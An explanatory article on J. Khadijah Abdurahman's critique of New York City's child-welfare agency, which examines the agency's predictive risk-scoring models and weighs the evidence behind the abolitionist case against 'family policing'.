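# Khadijah Abdurahman on family policing and child-welfare algorithms

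## Child protection, risk scores and Abdurahman's work

J. Khadijah Abdurahman is a writer, researcher and editor who argues that child-welfare agencies in the United States police families, especially poor and Black ones, and that the statistical models these agencies use to score families for risk extend that policing. Abdurahman is an abolitionist who wants the child-welfare system, which they call the "family policing" system, to shrink until it is gone while people build support for families that does not depend on it. Their main example is the Administration for Children's Services (ACS), New York City's child-welfare agency. Abdurahman makes this argument in a law-journal comment, *Calculating the Souls of Black Folk* (2021), and in a magazine essay, *Birthing Predictions of Premature Death* (2022), which draws on their years as a foster parent under the agency's supervision. Both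 texts assume some knowledge of how a report of maltreatment moves through the New York system.

### From the hotline to family court

A case starts with a call to the New York Statewide Central Register of Child Abuse and Maltreatment, which is both the state's hotline and its file of past reports. ACS receives more than 65,000 such calls a year, according to the website Defector. Gothamist's *'Deeply traumatic'* (2025) reports that lawyers at the Legal Aid Society, a nonprofit, argue that the state does too little to screen them.

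Investigators must respond to a report within 24 hours. In response to a lawsuit in August 2026, ACS said state law requires them to evaluate the child's home after every report, even one that may be false (Max, 2026, *Mother sues NYC, saying ACS harassed her family with false abuse reports*). Katie Valdez, who filed the lawsuit, says caseworkers came to her home repeatedly for more than a year, sometimes in the middle of the night, questioned her children and searched their bodies for signs of abuse. Her former partner has since pleaded guilty to filing false reports.

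Abdurahman tells a similar story. A supervisor at MercyFirst, the nonprofit that managed their foster placement for the city, accused them of beating their three-year-old nephew while putting him into a cab. Abdurahman says the accusation was retaliation for a complaint they had made about MercyFirst. The cab driver said no beating had happened, and a hospital doctor examined all five children in the household and certified that they were healthy. Two investigators still arrived at two in the morning and had each child undress to their underwear so they could check for bruises.

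An investigation lasts 45 to 60 days and ends with a finding of "indicated", meaning that investigators found enough evidence to support the allegation, or "unsubstantiated" (also called "unfounded"), meaning that they did not. Abdurahman's case ended as unsubstantiated, which Abdurahman points out is different from a finding of innocence. According to Abdurahman's 2021 comment, the state keeps an indicated report until ten years after the youngest child named in it turns 18. It seals an unfounded report and should delete it after ten years, but officials may reopen the file if a new report comes in before then. An indicated case also rules out jobs in schools and daycares for the parent, Abdurahman writes in the essay.

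Most of this activity concerns neglect, which the law separates from abuse. Abuse covers serious physical injury and sexual offences against a child. Neglect is a failure to meet a child's basic needs, and ACS includes a lack of adequate food, clothing, shelter or medical care. A family can lack all of these simply because it is poor. Defector reports that 75 per cent of ACS cases in 2023 alleged neglect alone, and that the agency found almost 80 per cent of that year's cases unsubstantiated.

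ACS investigated more than 84,000 children in 2019 and placed 4 per cent of them in foster care, according to the figures Abdurahman cites. More than 45,000 children that year were in preventive services, programmes such as parenting classes, therapy and home visits that are meant to keep children out of foster care. Nonprofits run these programmes under contract to the city, and often the same nonprofits manage foster homes. When a relative takes in a foster child, as Abdurahman did, this is called kinship foster care.

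A family court judge decides whether ACS may take a child or supervise a family against the parents' wishes. In an emergency, the agency can remove the child first and go to court afterwards. Two Black mothers are now leading a class action that disputes this power, alleging that ACS took their children illegally (Lau, 2026, *Lawsuit claims ACS emergency separations specifically target Black and Brown families*).

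### What a risk score predicts

*Using Predictive Analytics to Inform Child Welfare Preventive Services* (Weiner and Chor, 2019), a presentation on the ACS models, defines a predictive risk model roughly as one that uses data an agency already collects to identify people at risk of an adverse event. Its main example estimates the chance of "severe harm". The developers took about 200,000 children from investigations that ended in 2013 or 2014. For each child they assembled about 200 facts available by the seventh day of the investigation, including the number of earlier investigations and their findings, the types of allegation, the ages of the mother and siblings, and the community district. They then recorded which children became the subject of a substantiated allegation of severe harm within two years of the investigation's start, which was 5.7 per cent of them.

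A machine-learning program searches one part of these records for combinations of facts that tend to go with the outcome, and the developers test the result on the part they held back. The finished model estimates the probability of the outcome for each new case, and somebody has to choose the score above which the agency will act. At a cut-off that flagged about the top 15 per cent of children, the severe-harm model flagged half of those who went on to have the recorded outcome and 12 per cent of those who did not. Among 1,000 children, that means just under 30 correct flags and a little over 110 mistaken ones, so about one flag in five is right. Because the outcome is rare, the model can be much better than chance and still be wrong about most of the families it flags.

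The outcome these models predict is also only an entry in a file. A child whom nobody reports counts as unharmed whatever happens at home, while frequent calls about a family give a child more chances to count as harmed. Some models predict outcomes closer to actual maltreatment than others do. An early ACS model, described by the data scientist Ravi Shroff in 2017, estimated only whether a child already in the system would have another investigation. By that measure, the malicious calls about the Valdez family would have made a high score look accurate. A substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse is better evidence because an investigator has looked into it, but it still depends on who reports whom and what the investigator concludes.

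Richard Wexler, who directs the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, raised this objection at a 2018 panel in New York covered by The Imprint, a child-welfare news outlet. He argued that if investigators mistake a family's poverty for neglect, and the family is still poor a year later, they may well make the same mistake again, and the model's prediction will seem correct. His objection applies most strongly to models that predict any indicated report. The severe-harm model does not count neglect in the outcome it predicts, but the history it uses as input still includes neglect.

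Just Tech (2025) counted at least twenty-six jurisdictions that have considered or used AI tools for child-protection decisions. Jurisdictions use the scores differently. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, shows a score to the hotline staff who decide which reports to investigate. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, which draws on verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions, Wildeman (2026) found that caseworkers paid attention to extreme scores, disregarded those in the middle and were unlikely to change a decision to match the score. Their reason was often that the algorithm relied too heavily on past records and lacked context. This is some reason to doubt that scores simply take over decisions, but it is weaker evidence about New York, where ACS withholds the scores from caseworkers and uses them to choose which cases get a closer look.

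### How ACS came to use the models

In May 2016 Gladys Carrión, then the ACS commissioner, joined a panel at a White House event on foster care and technology. When the moderator raised the possibility of ACS adopting predictive models, she said it "scares the hell out of me", as The Chronicle of Social Change first reported. Abdurahman opens the 2021 comment with this exchange and also quotes her as saying that her system served only Black and brown families, and that she feared "widening the net under the guise that we are going to help them". Net-widening means bringing people under official supervision whom the authorities would otherwise have left alone.

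Later that year Zymere Perkins, a six-year-old whose family ACS had investigated several times, was killed by his mother's boyfriend. According to Reason, the boy had bruises, broken bones and no front teeth, and his mother had told caseworkers that he had fallen. The magazine also cites a state report on ten other children who died in the twelve weeks before him, each the subject of at least four complaints. Much of the public thought ACS had failed to step in. In Abdurahman's view, the agency was involved with the family but didn't offer help to a seriously ill mother who needed psychiatric care and stable housing. Carrión resigned, and David Hansell, a former Obama administration official, took over in March 2017. *Under David Hansell, New York City’s ACS Banks on Role of Data*, in The Chronicle of Social Change, describes the direction he chose.

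The modelling began before Hansell arrived, although Abdurahman's 2022 essay says it started when he commissioned academics from New York University and the City University of New York to build a model soon after his arrival. Weiner and Chor date the choice of outcomes to 2015–2016 and the first models to 2016–2017. A public records request by Lipton (2019), *Predictive analytics at NYC Administration for Children's Services*, also produced an ACS document on building capacity for predictive modelling, dated 24 May 2016, when Carrión was still in charge. The Perkins case therefore cannot have started the project. The move from development to daily use came after the case, under a commissioner who wanted data at the centre of the agency's work.

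ACS began using the severe-harm model in May 2018. At the panel that year, Andrew White, a deputy commissioner, promised that frontline caseworkers would have no access to the tool and that its main purpose would be to point families towards services, not to decide removals. Outsiders had little means of checking these promises. ACS refused Lipton's request for the algorithm, saying its disclosure could endanger someone's life or safety.

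In May 2025, The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* drew on an internal audit its reporters had obtained. According to the audit, the model used 279 variables and was trained on cases from 2013 and 2014. The variables included the family's neighbourhood, the mother's age, the caretaker's physical and mental health, and the length in minutes of calls about the child. They no longer included the child's race, which was among the predictors in the 2019 presentation. The auditors conceded that the model's predictions of severe harm were more likely to be wrong than right. They also found that it identified such cases more accurately than the rules of thumb ACS had used before, such as whether the child was under one year old.

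Part of that picture is now out of date. New York City requires its agencies to disclose their algorithmic tools every year. In the latest list, New York City's Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), ACS states that it has retrained the severe-harm model on investigations from 2012 to 2022. The number of tools has grown as well. ACS at first disclosed the severe-harm model and one other. It had four by the time of New York City's Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2025), and it has six in the 2026 edition:

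| Tool | First used | What it estimates | What ACS uses it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated Safety Analysis Protocol | May 2018 | Substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse within 24 months | Choosing about 3,000 of some 50,000 yearly investigations for extra review |
| Prevention Score Card | September 2021 | Indicated investigation within 24 months of starting preventive services | Grouping service providers by the risk of the families they serve, for fairer comparison |
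| Housing Prioritization | April 2023 | Application for homeless shelter within 12 months | Helping to decide which families to consider for 100 housing vouchers |
| Caseloads Projection | July 2024 | Number of open investigations by borough | Assigning staff |
| Service Utilization Model | January 2025 | Indicated investigation within 24 months of leaving preventive services | Finding low-risk families who have stayed in services a long time |
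| Family Team Conference Model | February 2025 | Indicated investigation within 24 months, scored about 100 days into preventive services | Choosing which families' planning conferences an ACS specialist will join |

Five of the six tools score families or children, while the caseload tool only forecasts workload. Three of those five predict any indicated investigation, including those for neglect, so Wexler's objection applies more strongly to them than to the severe-harm model.

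ACS says it uses the scores to set priorities and that its staff make the decisions. For the severe-harm model, the agency says, reviewers look for gaps in required documentation or practice and ask the field office to fix them, and neither they nor the investigators see the score. Nothing in the public record contradicts that. But the review can still affect the family. The Markup found that a senior specialist may direct investigators to take steps they would otherwise have skipped, and an ACS spokesperson confirmed that these can include more interviews with relatives and consultation with the agency's family-court lawyers. ACS does not tell the family or the family's lawyer that the model flagged the case. It also has not studied whether the extra review changes how cases end, including whether a child is removed, because it considers such an experiment unfeasible. ACS's claim that staff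 make the decisions is therefore well supported, but how the scores affect those decisions is unknown.

### Abdurahman's career and writing

Abdurahman came to the subject as a foster parent. ACS had removed their sister-in-law's four children and placed them in Abdurahman's home, alongside Abdurahman's own son. The adoptions took about two years to complete after the MercyFirst accusation. Abdurahman writes that they had no particular interest in data collection until they read *Automating Inequality* (2018) by the political scientist Virginia Eubanks. In her term "digital poorhouse", for the data systems that sort, monitor and discipline poor people, they found a way to describe what the family had been through.

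Abdurahman was a fellow at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of artificial intelligence, and at UCLA's Center for Critical Internet Inquiry. They founded We Be Imagining, a Columbia University project with a podcast, and co-founded The Otherwise School with a University of Washington department. According to their Georgetown Law biography, *Khadijah Abdurahman*, they are editor-in-chief of the technology magazine Logic(s) and research both predictive risk modelling in US family policing and technology in the Horn of Africa.

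*Calculating the Souls of Black Folk*, the more scholarly of the two main texts, draws on contracts, statutes and official reports, partly because ACS would not release the model. It argues that prediction and preventive services together widen surveillance, and that demands for fair and transparent algorithms do not address this. *Birthing Predictions of Premature Death* tells the story of the MercyFirst accusation and follows the data that such an encounter leaves behind. The Georgetown biography also lists recent work in *The Funambulist* and *Parapraxis*.

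## What "family policing" means and whether the comparison holds

Abdurahman shares the term "family policing" with Dorothy Roberts, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania who has written about race and child removal since the 1990s. In a 2022 interview with Boston Review, Roberts explained why she prefers it to "child welfare". When an agency receives a report, she said, it treats the report as an accusation instead of asking what the family needs. It investigates the parents, sometimes monitors them for years, and may take their children. She sees a counterpart in criminal justice for every part of this process.

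The term "family policing" can imply three claims, and the evidence for them differs considerably. The first is that the system resembles policing in its powers and methods. The second is that it has racist effects, meaning that Black and Indigenous families fare worse in it than white families in the same situation. The third and most ambitious is that the system's function is racial control. A reader can accept the first claim without accepting the third.

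### The powers of an investigator

The resemblance to policing is strongest in home visits. Caseworkers enter homes and inspect children's bodies, though Abdurahman points out that they aren't trained to tell an old bruise from eczema. Abdurahman writes that parents have, in practice, no Fourth Amendment protection against unreasonable searches. Nobody reads them their rights, and they aren't guaranteed a lawyer when the investigation starts. Roberts describes the law more precisely. She says the Fourth Amendment does apply to caseworkers, but agencies act as if they were exempt, and frightened parents let them in without a warrant. Police officers accompanying a caseworker can then enter homes they would otherwise need a warrant to search.

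A child-welfare visit leaves a record that can affect a family later. Abdurahman gives the example of a grandmother with an indicated case who looks after her grandchild while the mother is at work. If the mother's partner makes a vengeful report, the mother can lose custody for leaving the child with the grandmother.

The threat of removing a child matters even though few investigations end in removal. Roberts (2021), in *How I Became a Family Policing Abolitionist*, argues that the threat turns offers of help into orders. It also drives parents away from teachers and doctors, because the law requires these "mandated reporters" to pass on any suspicion of maltreatment.

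Child welfare work also differs from policing. An investigation ends with an entry in a register rather than a conviction, and the agency's legal task is to protect a child. ACS also gives some material help, such as housing vouchers. But these differences concern the agency's purpose more than what a family goes through during an investigation.

Abdurahman's own case shows these powers in use. A couple of weeks before the accusation, Abdurahman had complained to ACS that the foster agency would not finalise the adoptions. As a foster parent, Abdurahman had no right to turn the investigators away. Abdurahman used Google Street View and the cab receipt to show that the side of the building from which staff claimed to have seen the beating was boarded up. The investigators told Abdurahman to put the laptop away. One investigator said the whole thing sounded suspect, but they went ahead with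 the inspection.

One case can show that a report may set off a search in the middle of the night even when an investigator doubts it, but not how often agencies retaliate in this way, and the account is Abdurahman's alone. The family-defence lawyers they consulted were surprised only that the children were still at home, not by the false allegation, which suggests a pattern but doesn't measure how common it is. A defender of ACS could also say that the process worked, since the investigation did not substantiate the allegation and the family stayed together. Abdurahman answers that they had the skills and contacts to fight back, including an assemblywoman who took their complaint to the city's Department of Investigation. A teenage mother would probably not have had those skills or contacts.

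### Which families, and how many

In the 2022 essay, Abdurahman, citing Roberts, writes that agencies have investigated 53 per cent of all Black families in the United States. The figure is for children. Thomas and colleagues estimate in the journal *Child Maltreatment* that 53 per cent of Black children will have contact with child protective services by age 18, against 28 per cent of white children. A count of families would produce a different number, because a large family adds more children to the total than a small one.

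The corrected figure is still very high, and real case histories support it. *Cumulative Rates of Child Protection Involvement and Terminations of Parental Rights* followed the records of everyone born in California in 1999 until 2017. Agencies investigated roughly half of the Black and Native American children, compared with 26.3 per cent of all children. Duke University's *Cumulative Risks of Child Welfare System Involvement in the United States, 2016-2023*, the abstract of a talk by Wildeman, puts the risk of investigation at 32.2 per cent for all US children. It finds that the risk fell somewhat over those years but remained highest for Native and Black children.

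Foster care shows a similar gap. Black children made up 14 per cent of US children in 2018 and 23 per cent of those in foster care, according to Roberts. *Out-of-Home-Care Rates among Indigenous and Non-Indigenous Children* reports 1,419 placements per 100,000 Native children in 2021, compared with 782 per 100,000 other children. Within New York, investigations are concentrated in particular areas. Abdurahman cites an ACS official's estimate that about one in three children in Brownsville, a poor part of Brooklyn, would go through an investigation before turning 18.

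### Race, poverty and risk

A gap in rates does not by itself show that agencies treat Black families worse. The child-welfare researchers Brett Drake, Richard Barth and Emily Putnam-Hornstein argue that people report Black families more often partly because Black children face more danger, for reasons linked to poverty. Putnam-Hornstein, who helped develop the Allegheny model, also co-wrote a 2021 report for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. According to Abdurahman, the report attributes the disparity to more abuse in Black families and traces that abuse to slavery and segregation.

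Abdurahman replies that there is no evidence of more abuse in Black families. They point out that nearly 80 per cent of the subjects were white in the original study of "adverse childhood experiences", which agencies often cite to justify intervening. This is a weak reply, because a mostly white sample can show that abuse is common among white people but not how its rate compares with that of other groups. A better reply is that reports are a poor measure of danger. *Comparison of trends in CPS reports of child maltreatment (2026)* ranked the states by their rates of reports and of child maltreatment deaths. Only 14 states fell in the same third of both rankings, and the match was worse when the researchers separated children by race.

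The best evidence of unequal treatment compares children at equal risk. *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 200,000 allegations, relying on agencies' near-random assignment of call screeners and investigators. A call about a Black child was 55 per cent more likely to end in foster care than a call about a white child with the same potential for future maltreatment at home. Screeners accounted for up to 19 per cent of the gap and investigators for the rest. *Unwarranted Racial Disparity in U.S. Foster Care Placement* (2024), by Baron, Doyle and two of the same colleagues, also found in national data that Black children were placed at higher rates than white children at equal risk.

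This strongly supports the claim about racist effects, but it doesn't refute Drake, Barth and Putnam-Hornstein. Black children may face more danger on average, and agencies may still treat them differently from white children at the same level of danger. *Systemically Neglected* (2025), from the Center for the Study of Social Policy (CSSP), similarly argues that racism outside the system compounds racism inside it. The finding also complicates the abolitionist case, because the gap was concentrated in cases where maltreatment was likely to recur, and Baron and colleagues suggest that agencies may be harming white children by leaving them in dangerous homes.

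The disagreement is partly about remedies. Roberts would accept that poverty endangers children, because she objects that the state responds to poverty by investigating parents. If poverty causes the extra risk, that risk is at least as much a reason to give families money and housing as to investigate them.

### From a better system to no system

Roberts bases the claim about function on history. Enslavers could sell members of a family separately. After the Civil War, courts bound thousands of Black children to work for their families' former enslavers, and the US military used the removal of Native children as a weapon. Child-welfare services largely excluded Black families until the 1960s. When Black families gained access, agencies shifted from helping children at home to removing them, and foster care grew enormously.

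The timing is suggestive, but an institution's origins don't prove what it does now. Roberts herself told Abdurahman that the system descends from the English Poor Laws and has always been for poor people, including white people, so its history isn't only about race. Her evidence better fits a system that disciplines poor people, and does so more harshly if they are Black or Indigenous, than one whose sole function is racial control.

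In *Shattered Bonds* (2001), Roberts called for abolishing child protection and replacing it with a state system that truly promoted children's welfare. She then spent nine years on a panel overseeing reforms that Washington state had agreed to after a lawsuit over a girl it had moved between foster homes more than thirty times. The panel recorded some progress but could not fix the long list of failings. By 2021, influenced by this experience, the prison-abolition movement and organising among parents, she had stopped arguing for another reformed state system. *Torn Apart* (2022) makes the abolitionist case at book length.

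She sees the failure of reform as proof that the system is working as designed. But reform could also fail because an overstretched bureaucracy has a difficult job. Roberts also argues that agencies widened their investigations as they reduced foster care, but the Duke figures show that both have fallen nationally since 2016.

*To Abolish Family Policing*, Samudzi and Abdurahman's interview with Roberts in Parapraxis, sets out Roberts's two-part programme, which Abdurahman shares. Activists would shrink the present system through legislation, protest and refusal to take part, while communities would build separate support, such as mutual aid networks in which neighbours pool money, food and care.

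To shrink the system, Roberts borrows the idea of "non-reformist reforms", changes that reduce a system's power instead of making it run better. Her examples include ending mandated reporting, requiring caseworkers to get warrants, and giving parents a good legal team before anyone removes a child. How far the state would withdraw is less clear. She wants support that doesn't rely on the state, but she also wants the billions now spent on child welfare to go to income support and better living conditions, which a government would presumably have to fund.

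### Premature death and the genocide argument

Abdurahman's 2021 comment draws on the prison-abolition scholar Ruth Wilson Gilmore, who defines racism as the production and exploitation, by the state or outside the law, of "group-differentiated vulnerability to premature death". This definition can apply even if no official is prejudiced, as long as an institution exposes one group to early death more than others and the state allows it. Abdurahman therefore calls the system racist rather than "biased" or "unfair", and describes a path from surveillance and separation to prison, disability and death. The argument requires evidence that the system shortens lives.

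In the comment, Abdurahman also writes that the city's removal of Black children "may amount to genocide" if a formal review can demonstrate the required intent. Article 2(e) of the Genocide Convention covers forcibly transferring children of one group to another, if the perpetrators intend to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part. Abdurahman wants a citizens' tribunal to examine why the city removed so many Black children and how many it placed outside their culture.

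Intent is the main obstacle. Gilmore defines racism by its effects, so showing that a policy is racist in her sense does not show that anyone meant to destroy a group. A court might infer intent from a pattern of removals, but Abdurahman's discussion of genocide cites no order or statement that reveals such an aim. Placement is also a difficulty, because a child who goes to live with an aunt has not moved to another group. In 2019, 39 per cent of the city's foster children lived with relatives or close family friends, according to the ACS press release *Administration for Children's Services Announces Fewer Than 8,000 Children in NYC's Foster Care System* (2020).

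Abdurahman's comment opens with "nearly 50,000 children removed from their families" in 1995 and cites the same press release, but the release gives nearly 50,000 as the number of children in foster care at the time, many of whom would have entered in earlier years. ACS also did not exist yet, since NYC Administration for Children's Services (2021) dates the agency's work from 1996. The city now has fewer than 6,300 children in care by ACS's count. A drop that large is not evidence about intent in the 1990s, but it is hard to reconcile with a continuing plan to destroy a group.

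There is still a case for an inquiry. Abdurahman notes that family courts must consider the best interests of the individual child, while the Convention protects groups. A judge who decides one case at a time has no occasion to ask how thousands of removals affect a community.

### Whether removal protects children

The most serious objection to abolition is that some parents kill their children. About 2,000 children in the United States die from maltreatment each year. The magazine Governing reports that parents are more than 80 per cent of the perpetrators, while foster parents and legal guardians are involved in less than 0.5 per cent of deaths. Only about one US child in 200 is in foster care on a given day, so a small share is to be expected and the comparison is not decisive.

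Defenders of removal also point out that the rate of children entering foster care fell by 29 per cent between 2018 and 2023, while recorded maltreatment deaths per child rose by about 10 per cent. In *Foster Care and Child Maltreatment Mortality Rates in the US*, Edwards, Fong and Apel (2025) tested whether the two trends were connected. They used 3.4 million foster-care records and 24,108 deaths from 2010 to 2023 to check whether a state had more deaths in years when it removed fewer children. Their model controlled for lasting differences between states, national changes from year to year, poverty, unemployment and education.

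Fewer removals were not associated with more deaths. Each extra foster-care entry per 1,000 children was associated with slightly more deaths, 0.17 per 100,000 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.34). Edwards and colleagues say their study cannot establish cause and effect, does not test whether placement would save a particular child, and does not rule out that placement protects some groups of children.

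The study did not settle the question, although NCCPR (2026), the advocacy group that Wexler directs, announced that it had "settled the issue once and for all". Cohen's *How did peer reviewers let this one get by* collects objections from Drake, Barth, Putnam-Hornstein and another researcher, Sarah Font. States often record a death in the year they attribute it to maltreatment, which can be up to seven years after the child died. The model may therefore be comparing removals with earlier deaths, and if states remove more children after a run of deaths, that alone could produce the positive estimate. The counts are also unreliable. North Carolina's rose from 64 to 111 in one year after the state widened its sources, and for years Maryland reported every death it investigated. Drake adds that removing a child may prevent a death several years later.

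Edwards and colleagues tested their result against simulated errors in the death counts, and it held. The problem of timing is harder to dismiss, but it also affects the argument that falling removals are to blame for rising deaths, because people who make that argument have been using the same federal counts. The study is a good reason to doubt their claim. It is not much evidence for abolition, since no state has tried placing no children in foster care. Even New Jersey, with the lowest rate in the country, placed 0.7 children per 1,000 in 2022.

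Studies that follow individual children have produced conflicting results. Schneiderman, Prindle and Putnam-Hornstein studied more than 3.4 million California births. According to Child Welfare Monitor's *Report of Maltreatment*, they found that infants with one maltreatment report were almost twice as likely to die of medical causes as those with none, and that time in foster care reduced the risk for reported infants. *Foster care entry and later academic achievement among infants (2025)* linked placement in the first six months of life to better reading scores and attendance, more strongly for Black children. By contrast, NCCPR cites a Swedish study in which children placed in foster care were more than four times as likely to die by age 20 as comparably maltreated children who stayed at home. That would support Abdurahman's argument about premature death if the two groups were comparable,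 but agencies tend to remove the children they fear for most, and researchers cannot always see why.

Children can also be maltreated in foster care. *Child maltreatment among children in out-of-home care* (Dworsky, Shpiegel and McCrae, 2025) found that children maltreated in care were more likely than other maltreated children to suffer physical or sexual abuse. Agencies were also less likely to substantiate reports about children in care. That may mean agencies overlook abuse by the carers they supervise, or that more of these reports are false, as Abdurahman says theirs was.

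### A child in immediate danger

Abolitionists reject the suggestion that they would leave a child without help if a parent was likely to kill the child that night and would not let anyone in. Adeniyi-Dorsey, Katz and colleagues, in *Disrupting the False Dichotomy* (2026), answer with Gilmore's phrase that abolition "is not absence, it is presence". They want to build the housing, income, childcare and voluntary health care that keep families safe. Roberts adds transformative justice, in which a community tries to understand why violence happened, holds the person who committed it to account and repairs relationships where it can. She argues that the present system makes violence harder to discover, because mothers who report a violent partner risk losing their children.

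Much of this could plausibly prevent maltreatment. Edwards and colleagues cite Puls and colleagues, who found that each additional $1,000 of public benefits per person in poverty was associated with about 8 per cent fewer maltreatment deaths. The present system also fails in hard cases, as it did with Zymere Perkins. Abdurahman writes that, besides help for his mother, he might have needed to live with a relative. But if his mother had refused, somebody would have had to take him there.

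Roberts does not say in her keynote or interviews who would step in for a child in immediate danger once the system is gone. Under her nearer-term demands, an agency could still remove the child while the system shrinks, because requiring caseworkers to get a warrant assumes that there are still caseworkers and a judge to sign it.

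## Why Abdurahman says prediction and prevention extend policing

Abdurahman argues in the 2021 comment that while ACS removed fewer children, it used data to extend its supervision over families who kept theirs, so the drop in foster care was not the start of the shrinking that abolitionists want. The comment doesn't list its premises, but the argument depends on four: help from an agency that can remove children is coercive; the agency's records describe poor parents in detail but leave out the harm that public institutions do; prediction and "prevention" together bring more families under supervision; and nobody can predict a person's future from records like these.

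### Help from an agency that can take children

Ashleigh Washington, a doctoral candidate in social welfare at the City University of New York, has gathered detailed evidence of coercion. Her 2025 essay for Just Tech draws on 36 interviews with 13 Black parents and 1,300 pages of public records. A mother she calls Kaye said that within days of opening an investigation, ACS told her she could accept preventive services, accept them under court supervision, or lose her child. Kaye accepted the services without court supervision, which made them voluntary on paper. Parents also described signing away the privacy of their medical records while in an emergency room after a child's fall or in a hospital bed after giving birth. After Kaye withdrew her consent, her provider kept sharing information with ACS.

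Kiara Harris, a mother who spoke to Defector, also agreed to preventive services because she feared that ACS would otherwise take her daughter. She hoped to get nappies and other basics, but caseworkers instead made unannounced visits to her home, her daughter's school and the doctor's office.

Some of Washington's evidence points the other way. A few parents found parts of the counselling helpful, and one mother, whom Washington calls Kassy, refused it without losing her child. Three months after giving birth, Kassy had gone to the police to report that her son's father had assaulted her. An officer reported her to the child-abuse hotline, and caseworkers came that night and had her undress the baby. ACS did not substantiate the report but referred her to a parents' group, where she felt that staff were studying her. She left the group. When her caseworker objected, she threatened to find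 a lawyer, and ACS soon closed the case. Parents can therefore refuse, but Kassy expected new allegations when she did, and many parents do not know that they can.

A better defense of preventive services than Kassy's case is that when a child is in real danger, the alternative to pressuring parents to accept services is foster care, and most parents would prefer therapy. This justifies pressure on families who would otherwise face removal, but it does little to justify the pressure on Kaye or Kassy, because ACS did not substantiate the allegations against either of them.

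The study interviewed only 13 parents, so it cannot show how common any of this is. Washington's (2026) conference abstract in *Calculated Risks* gives different totals, with 39 interviews, 12 parents and over 1,200 pages. It also reports three interviews per parent, which would make 36 for 12 parents and 39 for 13, so the two accounts have probably swapped a figure. A bigger limit is that only two of the 13 parents knew ACS used algorithms. Parents told Washington they could feel the model's judgement in how caseworkers treated them, but caseworkers do not see the severe-harm score, and harsh treatment feels the same with or without one. The study is therefore good evidence about investigations and services but weak evidence about what prediction adds to them.

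### What the records hold and what they omit

Abdurahman writes in the 2022 essay that every dealing with ACS, the foster agency and the Medicaid clinics produced data about the household, including diagnoses, rescheduled appointments, notes on how the children looked and behaved, and whether the parent seemed to follow a clinician's instructions. A parent who pays for private care produces much less data. In the essay's example, the Allegheny model would treat a mother as having a history of mental illness if she had used a Medicaid clinic, but not if she had seen a private therapist.

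Abdurahman insists that Eubanks's term "digital poorhouse" be taken literally, as the physical chain of tablets, software, contracts and data centres that carries this information. Much of that chain runs through the nonprofits that ACS hires. Contractors that provide preventive services must enter families' details into the state's case-management system, an ACS tracking system and SafeMeasures, a subscription dashboard that ACS bought in April 2017 for $1.4 million under a sole-source agreement. Caseworkers carry the software on tablets during home visits. It prompts them for structured answers, because models can make little use of hurried shorthand, and the tablet's GPS lets their employer check how long they spend with each family. ACS can then use the data to train its models.

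According to Washington, at least 70 of the data points in one ACS model come from an assessment that caseworkers complete during services, and at least 21 more record enrolments in therapy programmes. Accepting help therefore gives the model more data, though she does not report whether enrolment raises or lowers a score.

Abdurahman also describes an earlier use of SafeMeasures in Los Angeles County, where the software predicted which children known to the child-welfare agency were likely to commit an offence and alerted their caseworkers. When the developer, then called the National Council on Crime and Delinquency, wrote its 2014 report, it had too little data to tell whether the pilot had reduced arrests, but it still suggested that more agencies test similar programmes.

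Abdurahman is equally concerned about what goes unrecorded. In 2017 Kroll, an investigations firm that New York State had chosen to monitor ACS, recommended that the agency use data from the housing authority and the police. Abdurahman objects that ACS would get police records about families but no count of how often officers brutalise Black children. It would learn how families behave in homeless shelters but not about the squalid conditions there, which also endanger children. Abuse in foster care would be missing too. A model built on such records can find danger only in the family, because the records describe only the family.

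One objection is that a model can detect danger without explaining it. Eiermann (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, cites early tests in which risk scores also predicted injury-related medical encounters. A hospital visit for an injury is not a caseworker's finding, so these results suggest that the scores reflect more than the agency's own habits.

It does not answer Abdurahman's point about causes. A child in a filthy shelter may well be at high risk, and a model may rightly flag that child, but the agency that receives the score is set up to work on the parent rather than the shelter. Leaving out the risk of harm in foster care would matter most if an agency used scores to decide on removal, because that decision requires comparing foster care with the home. ACS says it does not use its scores this way. The model that Weiner and Chor described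 in 2019 had foster-care history among its planned inputs, but it did not treat foster care as a harm to predict.

### Whether more families come under supervision

Abdurahman takes the net-widening argument from Roberts. Suppose a state sorts families by risk, offers services at home to those with low scores, and reserves close surveillance and foster care for those with high ones. Some of the low-risk families would previously have had no further contact with the agency, so the system extends to more people even though it looks gentler than treating everyone as a suspect. A caseworker now visits these families and takes notes, and each visit is a chance to find something wrong. This makes them more likely to have a child removed, although they were never likely to harm one.

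Abdurahman says the Family First Prevention Services Act of 2018 gave agencies a financial reason to enrol such families. The federal government had long shared the cost of foster care with the states, but only for children from families poor enough to qualify, who in some states made up as few as 38 per cent of those placed. Under the Act, states can also claim matching money for preventive services, with no income test, for both the children and the adults in a household. The child must be a "candidate for foster care", meaning at risk of imminent removal but able to stay at home safely with services. States decide who fits that description. Abdurahman concludes that agencies have no incentive to classify a family as anything but at risk. That is too strong, since states must still pay part of the cost, but the Act does give agencies some incentive to classify families as at risk.

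The Act pays for mental health care, substance abuse treatment, in-home parenting programmes and "kinship navigators", which are information services for relatives raising children. But a state must first try to charge Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, or another source. Abdurahman writes that once the services Medicaid covers are excluded, "all that remains" is data collection and predictive modelling.

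This does not follow. Abdurahman's own footnote concedes that Medicaid does not normally cover kinship navigators. More importantly, the rule determines which budget pays for a mother's therapy, and she receives it either way. The money also reaches services. In 2026 the federal Administration for Children and Families, in *ACF Awards $7.3 Million to Help States Build Prevention Infrastructure*, announced grants to help ten states provide and sustain evidence-based programmes under the same part of the law. Its head, Alex Adams, said such programmes made up only 2 per cent of federal child-welfare spending. That small share is another problem for Abdurahman's argument, because it makes the Act an unlikely cause of any large growth in supervision so far.

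In 2021 Abdurahman inferred a link between the Act and prediction from guidance on how to implement the law, and they were right. In its 2026 call for applications, *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants*, the federal agency says the projects it wants include models that identify candidates for foster care under the prevention programme.

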